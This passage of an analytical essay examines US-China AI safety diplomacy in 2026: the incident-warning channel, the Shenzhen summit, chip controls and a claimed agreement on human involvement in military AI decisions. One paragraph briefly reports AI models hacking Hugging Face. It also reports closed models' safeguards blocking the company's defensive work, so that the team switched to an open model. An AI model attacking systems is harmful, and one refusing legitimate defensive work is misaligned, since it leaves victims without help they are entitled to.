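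The new setting makes it easier, in principle, for either Bessent or He to trade cooperation on AI safety for something else, because they also negotiate over tariffs. Xi was reportedly seeking looser chip controls at the same summit, but there is no sign that he made the incident channel conditional on getting them. If suspicion had governed everything Beijing did, it would probably have insisted on that condition.

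### Other reasons to talk, or not to

Trump probably did more than Xi to limit what the two governments agreed. Two days before the summit, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Because of this opposition, Xi could call for human control with little risk of being asked to accept burdensome limits. Roytburg observes that this let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Xi's call is therefore weak evidence of what he would sign.

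Incidents in 2026 explain the timing of the talks better than any change in China's confidence. Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring. In the summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model instead. The episode could make a Chinese official both proud of Chinese AI and worried about American AI, and both reactions would make a warning channel more attractive.

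Some Chinese officials were worried about AI without any prompting from Americans. ABC News reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security, which handles counter-espionage, had recently called for faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so he may have been thinking of spies and political control as much as of accidents. Still, the leadership probably did not regard all talk of AI risk as an American trick while its own security chief was asking for stronger precautions.

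Given these other causes, it is hard to conclude that the backfire story had much influence in either direction. The talks stopped in 2025, when Washington lost interest, and resumed in 2026, when its interest returned. That pattern can be explained without any change in how strong Beijing felt.

### What has followed since September

The channel has developed slowly. At the October event, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested beginning with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. He thought approval from the top in Beijing mattered even if the first exchanges had little substance, because Chinese officials and experts would then know they could take part.

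*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the channel would carry direct alerts about serious incidents. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

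Washington's remote-access rule of 16 November then tested Beijing's attitude harder, probably unintentionally. Amodei had asked for this measure, among others, in an essay nine weeks earlier. There is no evidence that the essay caused the rule, but the Chinese officials who had treated it as a guide to American policy now looked less mistaken. If Beijing had wanted to make cooperation on safety depend on access to compute, this was the time to suspend the dialogue.

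Instead, Xi discussed AI with Trump in Shenzhen three days later. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump repeated that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

Bessent described something more definite in a television interview on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. This would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, but how far is uncertain because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of a "major military operation".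 The narrower wording would leave out much of what armed forces do with AI. There is no agreed text, so each side can choose the meaning it prefers.

Even so, in the same week Beijing protested against a chip rule and, by Bessent's account, accepted a principle about military AI. This is the best evidence that confidence had not made Beijing uninterested in such agreements. It also shows that Beijing's suspicion of containment did not make it withdraw from talks on a separate danger, just as its complaints in Geneva had not prevented the statement in Lima.

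Beijing behaved in much the same way before and after DeepSeek. In 2024 it sent officials to talk, complained about restrictions and accepted a general principle about human control. In 2026 it did much the same, but at a higher level and with a promise of regular contact. The higher level fits the idea that Beijing was confident enough to talk as an equal, but Washington had also raised the rank of its own negotiator and had proposed the channel. Suspicion explains Beijing's objections fairly well, and there is no clear case in which confidence led it to refuse an American offer of talks.

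The delay since September could become such a case. By early December there was no public report of a separate November session of the dialogue. The two governments may have counted the Shenzhen summit as that session, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, or they may have missed their date. If months pass without a meeting or any rules for the channel, it will start to look as though one government is stalling, but outsiders may not be able to tell which.

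No government has yet proposed a binding limit on AI development that would require both countries to give something up, so Beijing's confidence has not been properly tested. Trump opposes such limits, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In 2026 Chinese leaders only had to decide whether to talk. If a later administration proposed a verified slowdown, they would have to decide whether they expected to gain more from stopping or from continuing, and a belief that the controls had failed could affect that decision.
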